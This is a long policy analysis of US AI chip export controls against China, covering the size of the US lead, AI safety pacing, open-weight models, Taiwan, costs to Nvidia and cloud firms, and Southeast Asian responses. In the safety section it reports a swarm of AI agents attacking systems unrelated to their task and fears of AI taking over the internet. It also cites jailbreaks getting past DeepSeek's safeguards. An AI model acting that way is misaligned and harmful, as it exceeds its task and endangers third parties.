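The length of the lead matters in this case. Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves up to seven months to switch to new encryption, and most organizations have less money and expertise. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese open-weight models are about six or seven months behind in cybersecurity. If those models became able to find the same weaknesses in mid-2027, many American companies would still be using the old encryption. Another six months would give many of them time to finish switching. The US lead may be larger than Epoch AI's estimate, since the American models that found the weaknesses were more capable than any on the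 market.

The Council on Foreign Relations connected the NSA's warning to chip smuggling when it introduced McGuire's analysis of the Senate hearing. The connection is plausible but indirect. Anthropic and OpenAI also have more money than their Chinese rivals, so they might have found the weaknesses first even without chip controls. The two companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They have not published their methods, so outsiders cannot judge how much a spy could have done with the weaknesses. Every other laboratory can also now learn from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find.

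### Buying time to make AI safer

A lead could also give American developers time to make their own models safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes this argument in two essays. In the first, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development and describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to study how to control the models.

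The argument for chip controls follows in a few steps:

1. Developers need more time to make powerful AI safe.
2. US law can slow American developers but not Chinese ones.
3. If only the Americans slow down, China catches up or takes the lead.
4. The US should therefore hold China back while it slows itself down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." He wants the US to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Rhodium Group puts the position more bluntly, saying the US can safely slow down only if China does too. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also argues that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions now, and he supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking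 equipment.

How much time the controls could buy depends on three numbers:

lead afterward = lead now − time the US gives up + time China loses

Suppose the US is six months ahead. By the square-root rule, a year of strict enforcement would cost Chinese developers about three and a half months. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months:

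6 − 2 + 3.5 = 7.5

The US would stay ahead, but it would also stay ahead without stricter controls, by four months. If it instead gave up a whole year, it would fall behind even with them:

6 − 12 + 3.5 = −2.5

On these numbers, stricter controls determine who is ahead only if the US delays its AI development by 6 to 9.5 months. The range is rough. Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, so they would probably slow down somewhat when the Americans did, and the US could then delay longer and stay ahead. But the calculation suggests that chip controls could keep the US ahead through a moderate slowdown, not through the one or two years Amodei would like.

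Lifland (2026) makes a similar criticism for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead, so the US will probably need an agreement with China. He would stop AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume development and try to slow China down only if the talks failed.

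A lead over China also doesn't make American companies use it for safety. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" because leading US companies "are rarely more than a few months apart," according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic's closest rivals are therefore American, and they would still pressure it even if every Chinese developer ran out of chips. For this reason, Amodei wants new laws to bind all American developers. Without such laws, companies may not use a longer lead over China to make AI safer.

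Anthropic would profit from the policy it recommends. It competes with the Chinese developers that would lose compute, and its shares began trading in November 2026. Before the listing, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was already winning the AI race and had told investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. A leading company has an obvious reason to want everyone else to slow down. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily, 2026) makes the same accusation, although People's Daily, as a newspaper of China's ruling party, has its own interest.

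Some of Amodei's proposals, including outside evaluators and a government power to block Anthropic's models, would cost the company money. People who don't sell AI models also support the argument. Mowshowitz backs the three bills, though without having read them in full, and Lifland would slow China if negotiations failed. Anthropic's financial interest is a better reason to distrust its estimates, such as how large a lead the US could gain, than to reject the reasoning.

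### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are a problem for any policy based on a lead. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, China's military, a terrorist group or a criminal can copy them, and nobody can take them back. Chip controls don't apply to the download, and they do little to stop someone from running a few copies, which takes only a few dozen chips. American companies publish open-weight models too, and a Chinese user can start from those without training anything.

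But the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers who are short of chips. If stricter rules slow those developers, dangerous capabilities will also take longer to reach everyone who downloads their models. Defenders could use the extra months to fix software or prepare for an attack.

Chinese models also tend to have weaker safeguards. Anthropic cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528, a 2025 model, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. It also cites an April 2026 assessment that found a similar weakness in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. Slower Chinese development would therefore help limit misuse by third parties, even where it made no difference to the Chinese government.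 This benefit will shrink if Chinese developers stop publishing their best models.

### Whether months are long enough to matter

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the US can't simply stop developing AI while China continues. He asks what the US would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would turn into military dominance. Factories, energy, engineers, minerals and alliances also decide how strong a country is. A new fighter jet takes many years to develop, so a six-month lead in AI models will have little effect on it. He also asks why anyone should expect the US to keep control of an AI powerful enough to outweigh everything else.

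The cryptographic weaknesses show that a lead of months can matter in defense, and it can matter in attack as well. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports from June 2026 that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. If those reports are right, the US is already turning a short lead into an advantage over its rivals. It is harder to say how much this protects Americans, because most such operations are secret.

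Anthropic, which supports controls, thinks the US could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it tightened them and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. If the lead starts at six months and grows by three and a half months with each year of strict enforcement, it would take almost two years to reach 12 months and about five to reach 24. Chip rules alone would therefore barely get the US to 12 months by 2028. Any further gain would have to come from blocking distillation, or from American AI speeding up its own development more than Chinese AI can.

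### Whether controls make a dangerous race worse

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how an early concern about anyone misusing advanced AI turned into a concern about China, which led the US to speed up its own companies while slowing China's. Critics fear that each side will treat the other's progress as a threat and skip safety tests to keep up. A country that expects its rival to cut it off has more reason to put speed ahead of safety.

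There are signs of this distrust in China. An editorial in the state-backed Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to hold back Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that, as well as calling for an AI slowdown, the essay asked Washington to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Amodei's plan does include holding China back, so Chinese readers had some reason to doubt that it was only about safety.

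*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, who wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race." Liu also said he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI openly and cheaply. But the race he describes is between companies. He expects AI to take over his work and sees no point in holding back while other developers continue, and looser chip rules would not change that.

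Anthropic replies that a close race is the most dangerous kind, because companies rush out new models and governments hesitate to regulate when a rival is right behind them. This is a good argument about the leading country, but it applies much less to the country behind, which may take more risks as the gap grows. The controls also didn't start the competition. In 2017, five years before the first chip rule, China's government set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

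### Agreements on AI safety

A safety agreement could protect the US from dangers that a lead can't, such as a Chinese developer losing control of a model, but tight controls could make an agreement harder to reach. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

Salib nevertheless argues that the US should be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a deal in which both countries slow down. That works only if the US is willing to give up the throttling in return. China would have nothing to gain by negotiating over a law meant to preserve an American lead forever, but it might negotiate if the president could relax the restriction as part of a deal.

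Anthropic expects talks with China to go best when the US has a large advantage. So far the controls have not prevented modest cooperation. Amodei notes that the White House took steps in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. But Chinese companies could still rent American chips freely at the time, so this doesn't show what China would agree to under much stricter rules. The Institute for Progress, which wants tighter limits on remote access, also recommends using the US-China AI dialogue to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

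Some of the same measures could help with verification. A limit on training runs is hard to check if hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips are in unknown places. Stopping smuggling would make chips easier to count. But if the controls led China to rely on its own factories, the US would know less about how many chips China had.

### Taiwan

TSMC makes most of the world's best AI chips in Taiwan, about a hundred miles off the coast of China, which claims the island. A war or blockade that stopped TSMC's factories there would cut the US off from most new AI chips. If Chinese companies can use those chips too, China would also lose them. The stricter the controls, the less China would lose if production stopped, and the more the stoppage could narrow the American lead. Chinese leaders who believed that AI would soon give the US a lasting military advantage might also see a reason to attack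 or blockade Taiwan before then.

AI chips are only a small part of what China would risk in a war over Taiwan. A war could bring in the United States, cut China's trade with its largest customers and stop the supply of ordinary Taiwanese chips that Chinese manufacturers use in phones and cars. Capturing the factories would not help much, since they depend on foreign equipment, parts and maintenance. China's claim to Taiwan is also much older than the chip rules, so stricter rules probably add little to the risk of war. Even a small increase matters, though, because a war could do the US far more harm than a Chinese lead of a few months. More chip factories outside Taiwan would reduce the danger, but they take years to build.

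### Whether dependence gives the US more leverage

Jensen Huang and others who oppose tighter controls would rather keep China dependent on American chips. If Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia's chips and rent computing power from American cloud companies, the US can threaten to cut them off when it needs something from Beijing. A complete ban would give up that threat, because the US would have nothing left to withhold.

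The argument is stronger for renting out chips than for selling them, because only renters would lose access to their chips if the US cut them off. They would still keep any models they had already trained. Renting through American cloud companies would also let the US see who the customers are.

China's government also influences how dependent its companies become on American chips. It held back H200 imports after the US had licensed them, and Rhodium Group expects it to keep pursuing self-reliance even if US policy remains unclear. If China imports only as many American chips as it needs until its own factories catch up, the US gains leverage for a few years but helps China through the period when export controls would hurt it most.

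## What chip controls cost the US economy

Nvidia's lost sales are the most visible cost of the controls, but the US economy may lose much less than the value of those sales. If Nvidia can't sell a chip in China, it may sell it to someone else. Even if nobody else wants it, part of the price would have gone to TSMC in Taiwan and to memory makers in South Korea. Some American companies also gain when Chinese buyers drop out of the market.

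### Nvidia's sales to China

In the year to January 2022, the last before the first chip rule, Nvidia earned about $7.1 billion in China and Hong Kong, or 26% of its revenue. It has since changed how it counts. According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), it now assigns each sale to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters. Nvidia's *Segment Information* applies the new method back to fiscal 2024, and a later quarterly filing by Nvidia continues the series:

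| Period | Revenue from China | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2022 (old method) | $7.1 billion | $26.9 billion | 26% |
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| Six months to July 2026 | $12.4 billion | $177.8 billion | 7% |

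Nvidia's sales to China grew despite the first two rounds of controls. In November 2023, Nvidia warned that these sales would decline significantly (Fortune, 2023), but its revenue from Chinese customers doubled over the following fiscal year, while the H20 chip was on sale. That revenue fell only after the US restricted the H20 in April 2025. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell faster than the revenue from China because sales elsewhere grew so quickly.

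One way to estimate the loss is to assume that Chinese customers would have kept their 19% share:

lost sales = (0.19 ÷ 0.81 × sales outside China) − actual sales to China

This gives about $26 billion for the year to January 2026 and another $26 billion for the next six months, a rate of roughly $53 billion a year. Jensen Huang gave a similar figure in August 2025, when he put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to Fortune (2025).

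Both figures are probably too high. They depend on the assumptions that Nvidia could have made the extra chips and that Chinese companies would have raised their spending as fast as American ones. They also count sales that Beijing blocked as losses from US controls. By May 2026, BIS had cleared H200 sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but China had not formally approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026).

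Most of Nvidia's remaining revenue from China does not come from AI chips for Chinese data centers. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia shipped no Hopper data center chips, which include the H20 and H200, to China, but customers headquartered there still brought in about $4.6 billion. Some of them may make gaming computers, and others may build servers for buyers in other countries.

### The charge on unsold H20 chips

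Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter when the US imposed the license requirement. It took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell and parts it had promised to buy. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, was 60.5% that quarter and 74.9% a year later.

Nvidia expected to lose another $8 billion of H20 sales in the next quarter, according to Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*. Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China fell from about $9.7 billion to $4.0 billion.

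AMD, whose chip for China fell under the same requirement, also took a charge, of about $800 million. Nvidia took much of its charge because the rule changed suddenly. If the government had announced the requirement before Nvidia ordered the parts, Nvidia would still have lost the sales but would not have been left with the inventory. But advance notice also gives Chinese companies time to stockpile, as they did with high-bandwidth memory.

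### If the chips are sold out

Supporters of the controls have a simple reply to all these figures. When Nvidia has more orders than chips, a chip that doesn't go to China goes to the next customer in line, and Nvidia earns the same money. The loss therefore depends on how many of the chips find no other buyer:

lost profit = number of chips × profit per chip × share that finds no other buyer

Suppose a new rule stops Nvidia from selling China 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, with a gross margin of 75%, about Nvidia's margin in late 2026. The order is worth $3 billion, of which $750 million covers the cost of making the chips and $2.25 billion is gross profit.

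| | Waiting list | Spare supply, chips not yet made | Spare supply, chips already made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | none | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Production cost saved | none | $750 million | none |
| Lost profit | none | $2.25 billion | $3 billion |

If Nvidia has a waiting list, an American cloud company might take all 100,000 chips. Nvidia then loses nothing, and customers further back in line get their chips a little sooner. If Nvidia has spare supply, nobody else buys the chips. Nvidia loses only the profit on the sale if it hears early enough to cancel production, but if the chips are already in a warehouse, it also loses the $750 million it spent making them. Most real cases fall in between. If Nvidia sells 80,000 of the chips to another buyer and cancels the other 20,000, it loses $450 million in profit.

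The reply holds only if other customers want the same chip. An H200 is useful anywhere, but Nvidia deliberately made the H20 weak to satisfy US rules, so a customer who could buy an H100 had less reason to want an H20.

Nvidia's data center revenue still grew in the quarter after the H20 rule of spring 2025, from $39.1 billion to $41.1 billion. That $2 billion increase was the smallest in more than a year, and the next two quarterly increases were each over $10 billion. Sales to other customers more than made up for the lost H20 sales, but Nvidia would probably have earned more that quarter if it had kept the H20 sales too.

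Nvidia lowered the top revenue goal for that year's executive bonuses from $190 billion to $160 billion because of the H20 controls, according to The Energy Mag. Actual revenue was $215.9 billion, which exceeded even the original goal.

### Which case held in 2026

For most of 2026, the supply of AI chips was tight. Nvidia had reported that its cloud chips were sold out in November 2025, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4*. In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia said it was "currently experiencing certain supply constraints." Its commitments to buy parts and factory capacity more than doubled in three months, from $119 billion to $279 billion, and reached $390 billion by November, according to secwatch.observer.

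Memory is in short supply worldwide, and when it limits production, making H200s for China can leave American customers with fewer of Nvidia's better chips. Each H200 contains 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and each newer B300 contains 288, so 100,000 H200s contain enough memory for about 49,000 B300s. Those B300s would have somewhat more total computing power than the H200s. The swap isn't exact, because the two chips don't use identical memory stacks.

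A waiting list can also include customers who can't pay. Nvidia warned in the same filing that many AI cloud companies and model developers lack the financing to get the chips they want. It has begun to back some of them financially. It promised to rent up to $36 billion of computing power from cloud companies that buy its products, and it guaranteed up to $105 billion in lease and power payments for an Ohio data center campus that OpenAI will use. Alibaba or Tencent could have paid from their own profits. If Nvidia replaces such a buyer with one that depends on Nvidia's financial backing, its revenue looks the same but carries more risk.

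Investors grew more worried in the fall, and the PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). But share prices don't measure orders. On November 17, Nvidia forecast $130 billion of revenue for the current quarter, up from $115.8 billion, and raised its growth forecast for the following fiscal year from 70% to about 75%, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026).

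If demand weakens in 2027, the same controls will cost much more. Nvidia has committed to buying parts years ahead, and Kerravala reports that Nvidia's supply agreements run through the end of the decade. If sales slowed, the company would want every customer it could get, including Chinese ones, and could face larger charges like the one for the H20.

### Southeast Asia

Nvidia reports few direct sales to Southeast Asian companies. Customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China brought in only $2.6 billion in the six months to July 2026, or 1.4% of revenue. But Nvidia sells most of its chips to server makers and other large direct customers. If Dell or a Taiwanese company builds the server, Nvidia counts the sale as American or Taiwanese, even when the server goes to Malaysia.

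The November rule quickly disrupted this trade. Nvidia warned its customers that they could face legal trouble for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Dell, Super Micro and other server makers then received instructions to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*). The halt seems to go further than the rule's license requirement, though perhaps only until companies understand the rule. Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply (TechSpot, *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia*).

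Nanos and colleagues estimate the affected trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, based on trade that looks like smuggling into China. The estimate leaves out servers that Chinese customers rent in Malaysia. Even if all $11 billion went to Nvidia, it would be less than 3% of the $424 billion the company is on course to earn in its fiscal year.

Nvidia has also lost individual customers. According to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List on November 23, including Megaspeed, which had reportedly imported billions of dollars of Nvidia chips.

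The rental business is probably Nvidia's largest potential loss in the region. Before the rule, IFP expected Chinese companies to rent an extra 1.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, though not all of them in Southeast Asia. That is about 710,000 Blackwell chips, or $21 billion at $30,000 each. With a waiting list, other customers would buy most of them.

### The rest of the chip industry

Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva tried to measure the harm to American suppliers more broadly in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They compared American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to US export controls with other American companies, before and after the controls.

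The affected suppliers' shares fell about 2.5% more than market movements would explain. They lost an average of $857 million each in market value, or about $130 billion in total. Bank lending to them fell, as did their profits and employment. They also became more likely to stop selling to Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the researchers found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with new ones in the US or allied countries.

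The study is good evidence that export controls can hurt suppliers, but it has limited relevance to AI chips today because it covers many products and controls from years when suppliers didn't have many other buyers waiting. The $130 billion is a one-time change in what investors thought the companies were worth. It includes expected losses far into the future, so it can't be compared directly with a year's sales.

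*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates what would happen if the US chip industry lost all its sales to China. Long wrote it for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies. In the report's model, American chip companies lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year, cut research spending by $14 billion, or 24%, and employ about 80,000 fewer people.

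That scenario covers far more than AI chips, including the ordinary processors, memory and communication chips that American companies can still sell to China. The research figure also seems to follow almost directly from the sales figure, since $14 billion is 18% of $77 billion, close to the share of sales the industry usually spends on research. A company that finds other buyers, or has more cash than it can use, doesn't have to cut research at that rate.

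The estimate better reflects the harm from a general break with China than the harm from stricter AI chip rules. It would be more relevant to those rules if China retaliated by shutting out American chips that the US still allows it to buy.

### Cloud companies

Cloud companies lose rental income instead of chip sales. No public figure covers the total loss, but Tencent's Japanese contract can be used for a rough estimate. Tencent is paying $1.2 billion for the use of 15,000 B200 chips, or about $32,000 per H100-equivalent over the life of the contract. At that price, a million H100-equivalents would bring in $32 billion, or about $6 billion to $11 billion a year if spread over three to five years.

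Most of the known rentals go through operators in Southeast Asia and Japan, so much of this loss would fall outside the US. An American cloud company that rents chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers would lose business if BIS refused it a license. But it could still offer those customers chips in the US and, while computing power is scarce, rent the Malaysian chips to someone else.

This helps explain why American cloud companies don't always side with Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft have supported tighter curbs on exports to China, according to The American Bazaar, even though Microsoft had opposed the country caps in the AI Diffusion Rule. Both companies buy enormous numbers of AI chips, so they gain when fewer go to China, but the Diffusion Rule would have limited where they could build their own data centers.

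### Research, software and compliance

Over the long run, lower sales could leave less money for research. Nvidia shows no sign of this so far. It spent $6.3 billion on research and development in the quarter to April 2026, up 58% from a year earlier. If its research budget rose in proportion to revenue, an extra $53 billion a year from China would add about $4 billion to it. But Nvidia already has far more money than it spends on research. In the quarter to October, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (2026). A smaller chip company that depends on Chinese customers would find it harder to absorb a loss.

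Losing software developers may be a larger long-run cost. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software, and the code they share makes the chips more useful to everyone else. When Chinese developers switch to Huawei, Nvidia loses their contributions. Nvidia's filing for the quarter to April 2026 lists a related risk, that demand for its products could fall if developers run popular open-source AI on competitors' platforms.

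This cost comes more from tightening the rules than from the earlier controls. A Chinese developer who rents Blackwell chips in Malaysia, or uses smuggled ones in Shanghai, still writes code for Nvidia's CUDA software. Closing those routes gives the developer a much stronger reason to learn Huawei's tools. Nobody has a good estimate of what that would cost Nvidia. The effect depends on whether Huawei can make enough chips for the developers who switch.

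Companies must also pay people to check their customers. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would expand its export control programs to monitor more closely how customers access and use its technology, and its board set up a committee to supervise this work. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) quotes Zhang Xiaorong, the director of a Beijing research institute, who predicted that the committee would lead to "self-imposed restrictions" and a gradual loss of competitiveness. The article was published by the state-backed Global Times, which has its own reasons to discourage strict compliance.

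Nvidia's direct spending on export compliance is small. All its sales and administrative costs came to $1.3 billion in the quarter to April 2026, or 1.6% of revenue. If export compliance made up a tenth of those costs, it would come to $130 million a quarter. A small reseller or data center operator has to do many of the same checks with far less revenue to pay for them. A company may also lose more from sales it turns down out of caution than it spends on the checks.

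### Who gains

When Chinese companies can't rent American chips, other customers face less competition for them. If Chinese companies rent 670,000 to 1 million of the roughly 9 million H100-equivalents that King counted on the open market, removing them would cut demand by about 7% to 11%. If each 1% cut in price increases demand from everyone else by about 1%, rental prices would have to fall by roughly 7% to 11% for other customers to rent the idle chips.

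American start-ups and universities would benefit from lower rents for AI chips. If they rent from an American cloud company, the company loses what they save, so the country as a whole gains little. It gains more when Americans rent from foreign operators. Buyers of new chips may get them sooner but not more cheaply, since Nvidia has little reason to cut prices while it has a waiting list.

American AI developers also gain if their Chinese competitors fall further behind. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep customers who would otherwise switch to a cheaper Chinese model, and could charge them more. The size of this gain depends on how much the American lead grows and on whether American developers still compete with each other. But American businesses can download Chinese open-weight models and run them without paying a license fee, and if those models improve more slowly, the businesses lose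 a cheap alternative.

### The costs beside US GDP

The table compares the main figures with $30 trillion, slightly less than US gross domestic product, the value of everything the country produces in a year. It doesn't subtract sales to replacement buyers from lost revenue, so most of the amounts are upper limits.

| Cost | Amount | Share of GDP | Source of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's lost sales to China | up to $53 billion a year | 0.18% | Controls before November 2026, and Beijing's own limits |
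| H20 charge | $4.5 billion, once | 0.015% | April 2025 license requirement |
| Chips for new Chinese rentals in 2027 | $21 billion | 0.07% | November 2026 rule |
| Suspected smuggling trade | $11 billion a year | 0.04% | November 2026 rule and stronger enforcement |
| Rental income from Chinese customers | $6–11 billion a year, much of it foreign | 0.02–0.04% | November 2026 rule |

GDP would fall by less than these amounts because it counts only the value added in the US. For Nvidia's chips, that is at most about 75% of revenue, the company's gross margin. If no other customer bought any of the chips, the losses on sales to China, new rentals and suspected smuggling would total about $64 billion a year, or 0.2% of GDP. If there were a long waiting list of other buyers, the losses could be close to zero. The $77 billion in ITIF's broader scenario is about 0.26% of GDP, also before subtracting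 foreign costs.

A loss of 0.2% of GDP would still be serious for the companies and workers who bore it. Nvidia stock is a large part of many Americans' retirement savings, so a fall in its price also affects people outside the chip industry. But the current costs are too small to visibly affect the growth of the whole economy.

Most of the loss in China has already happened. Since at least May 2026, Nvidia's forecasts have assumed no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centers, so a further ban on sales there would not lower them. Withdrawing the H200 licenses would end sales that had brought about 40,000 chips into mainland China by November. At $30,000 each, those chips were worth $1.2 billion, and the 25% tariff would have given the US government about $300 million of that.

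Tightening the rules on third countries puts more money at risk, because Nvidia and its customers there still expected to grow. The Remote Access Security Act would also directly cost American cloud companies money, since it would cover Chinese customers who rent chips inside the United States. The cloud companies have not published how much those customers pay them.

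## How other countries and China respond to stricter rules

The US can write rules for chips in Malaysia, but it needs Malaysia's help to find out where the chips are. Malaysian customs officers see the shipments, and American inspectors can visit a data center there only if the Malaysian government lets them. Countries that dislike US rules can try to buy chips from China instead.

Singapore can help the US enforce its chip rules even when the chips never enter Singapore. Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore in 2025, but companies there used only about 1% of the chips, according to *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Most of the rest went straight to other countries. Singapore's customs officers can't inspect those chips, but the police can question the companies that ordered them.

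Singapore cooperated with the US in the Megaspeed case. In February 2025, it began investigating several companies over possible false declarations about server purchases, and in June it helped the US Bureau of Industry and Security inspect Megaspeed. Singapore warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning because she had knowingly given the police inaccurate information. The US didn't put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 2026. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department had stalled the listing for months, so even a cooperative host country can't make up for delays in Washington.

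### How governments reacted to the November rule

Singapore offered to cooperate. The day after the announcement, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his government could help the US check how companies in Singapore use their chips. He also promised firm action against businesses that use Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, although Singapore does not enforce those controls itself. In return, Singapore wants to keep buying American technology. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to work on "trusted access" to that technology for users in Singapore.

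Malaysia has more to lose, since data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or about $30 billion (Mustaffa, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, 2026). Even so, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data center operators should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The government also asked the US to clarify the rule and began looking into alleged re-exports of chips (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

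When the US added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List a week later, Malaysia told data center operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them services. That goes further than the Entity List, which restricts shipments of goods but not leases. DayOne, one of the region's largest data center companies, then dropped one of the seven as a tenant, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

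Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on this cooperation on December 1. He said Malaysia would accept a US condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies can be exported only to the US, but would not agree to stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His remarks were about chip manufacturing, so they don't directly conflict with the November rule, which restricts what data centers can receive and rent out. But they suggest Malaysia would resist a demand to exclude Chinese companies altogether.

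Thai officials played down the rule. The finance ministry said that chips might take somewhat longer to obtain but that the rule could help bring order to the data center industry (Posttoday, 2026). The central bank expected a limited impact (Thailand Business News, *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs*, 2026). The investment board pointed out that Thailand's main digital investors are American (bangkokbiznews, *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ*, 2026).

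Garcia Herrero (2026), an economist at Natixis, a French bank that lends to data centers in the region, is less reassuring about Thailand. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, she estimates that more than 45% of the capacity now running in Thailand, and in Malaysia, has links to China. Both claims could be true, because American companies may lead in new investment while Chinese ones use much of the existing capacity. Thai officials also have a reason to keep investors calm.

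### Shipments, chips and loans

Shares in Malaysian data center companies fell sharply on November 17 in an early reaction to the rule, with MN Holdings losing as much as 19% during the day, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

The reported halt in server shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is less certain. It comes from a Financial Times article based on three unnamed people, who did not make clear whether the halt was temporary. Nvidia, Dell and Super Micro did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The claim that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips has even weaker support. Nanos and colleagues say only that this has been reported, and they name no operator or buyer.

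There is better evidence that banks have become cautious, because Reuters and Bloomberg each spoke to people involved in the loans. The table combines the cases in a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), with those in an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026).

| Borrower or project | Amount | Reported effect |
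|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | Lenders' checks delayed |
| Zankore, Indonesia | up to $3.1 billion | Search for more lenders stalled |
| PaleBlueDot, for a site in South Korea | about $600 million | Lenders ask whether it needs a license |
| Aolani, Singapore | $480 million | A bank asks additional questions |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | One bank withdrew |
| A data center in Thailand | $300 million | Some funds withdrew |

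Together these loans come to about $11.5 billion, nearly a third of the $36.9 billion that borrowers in the Asia-Pacific region raised for data centers in 2026 up to December 2. That total was 45% higher than in 2025, but borrowers raised most of it before the rule. Bloomberg had not reported any cancelled deals by late November, according to *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026).

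The South Korean case shows that the rule can affect deals outside the five countries BIS named. PaleBlueDot is an American company, but it plans to serve Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, so lenders want to know whether it will need a license for remote access. Garcia Herrero adds that deals in Japan are under review and that the rule might also cover ByteDance's data centers in Finland.

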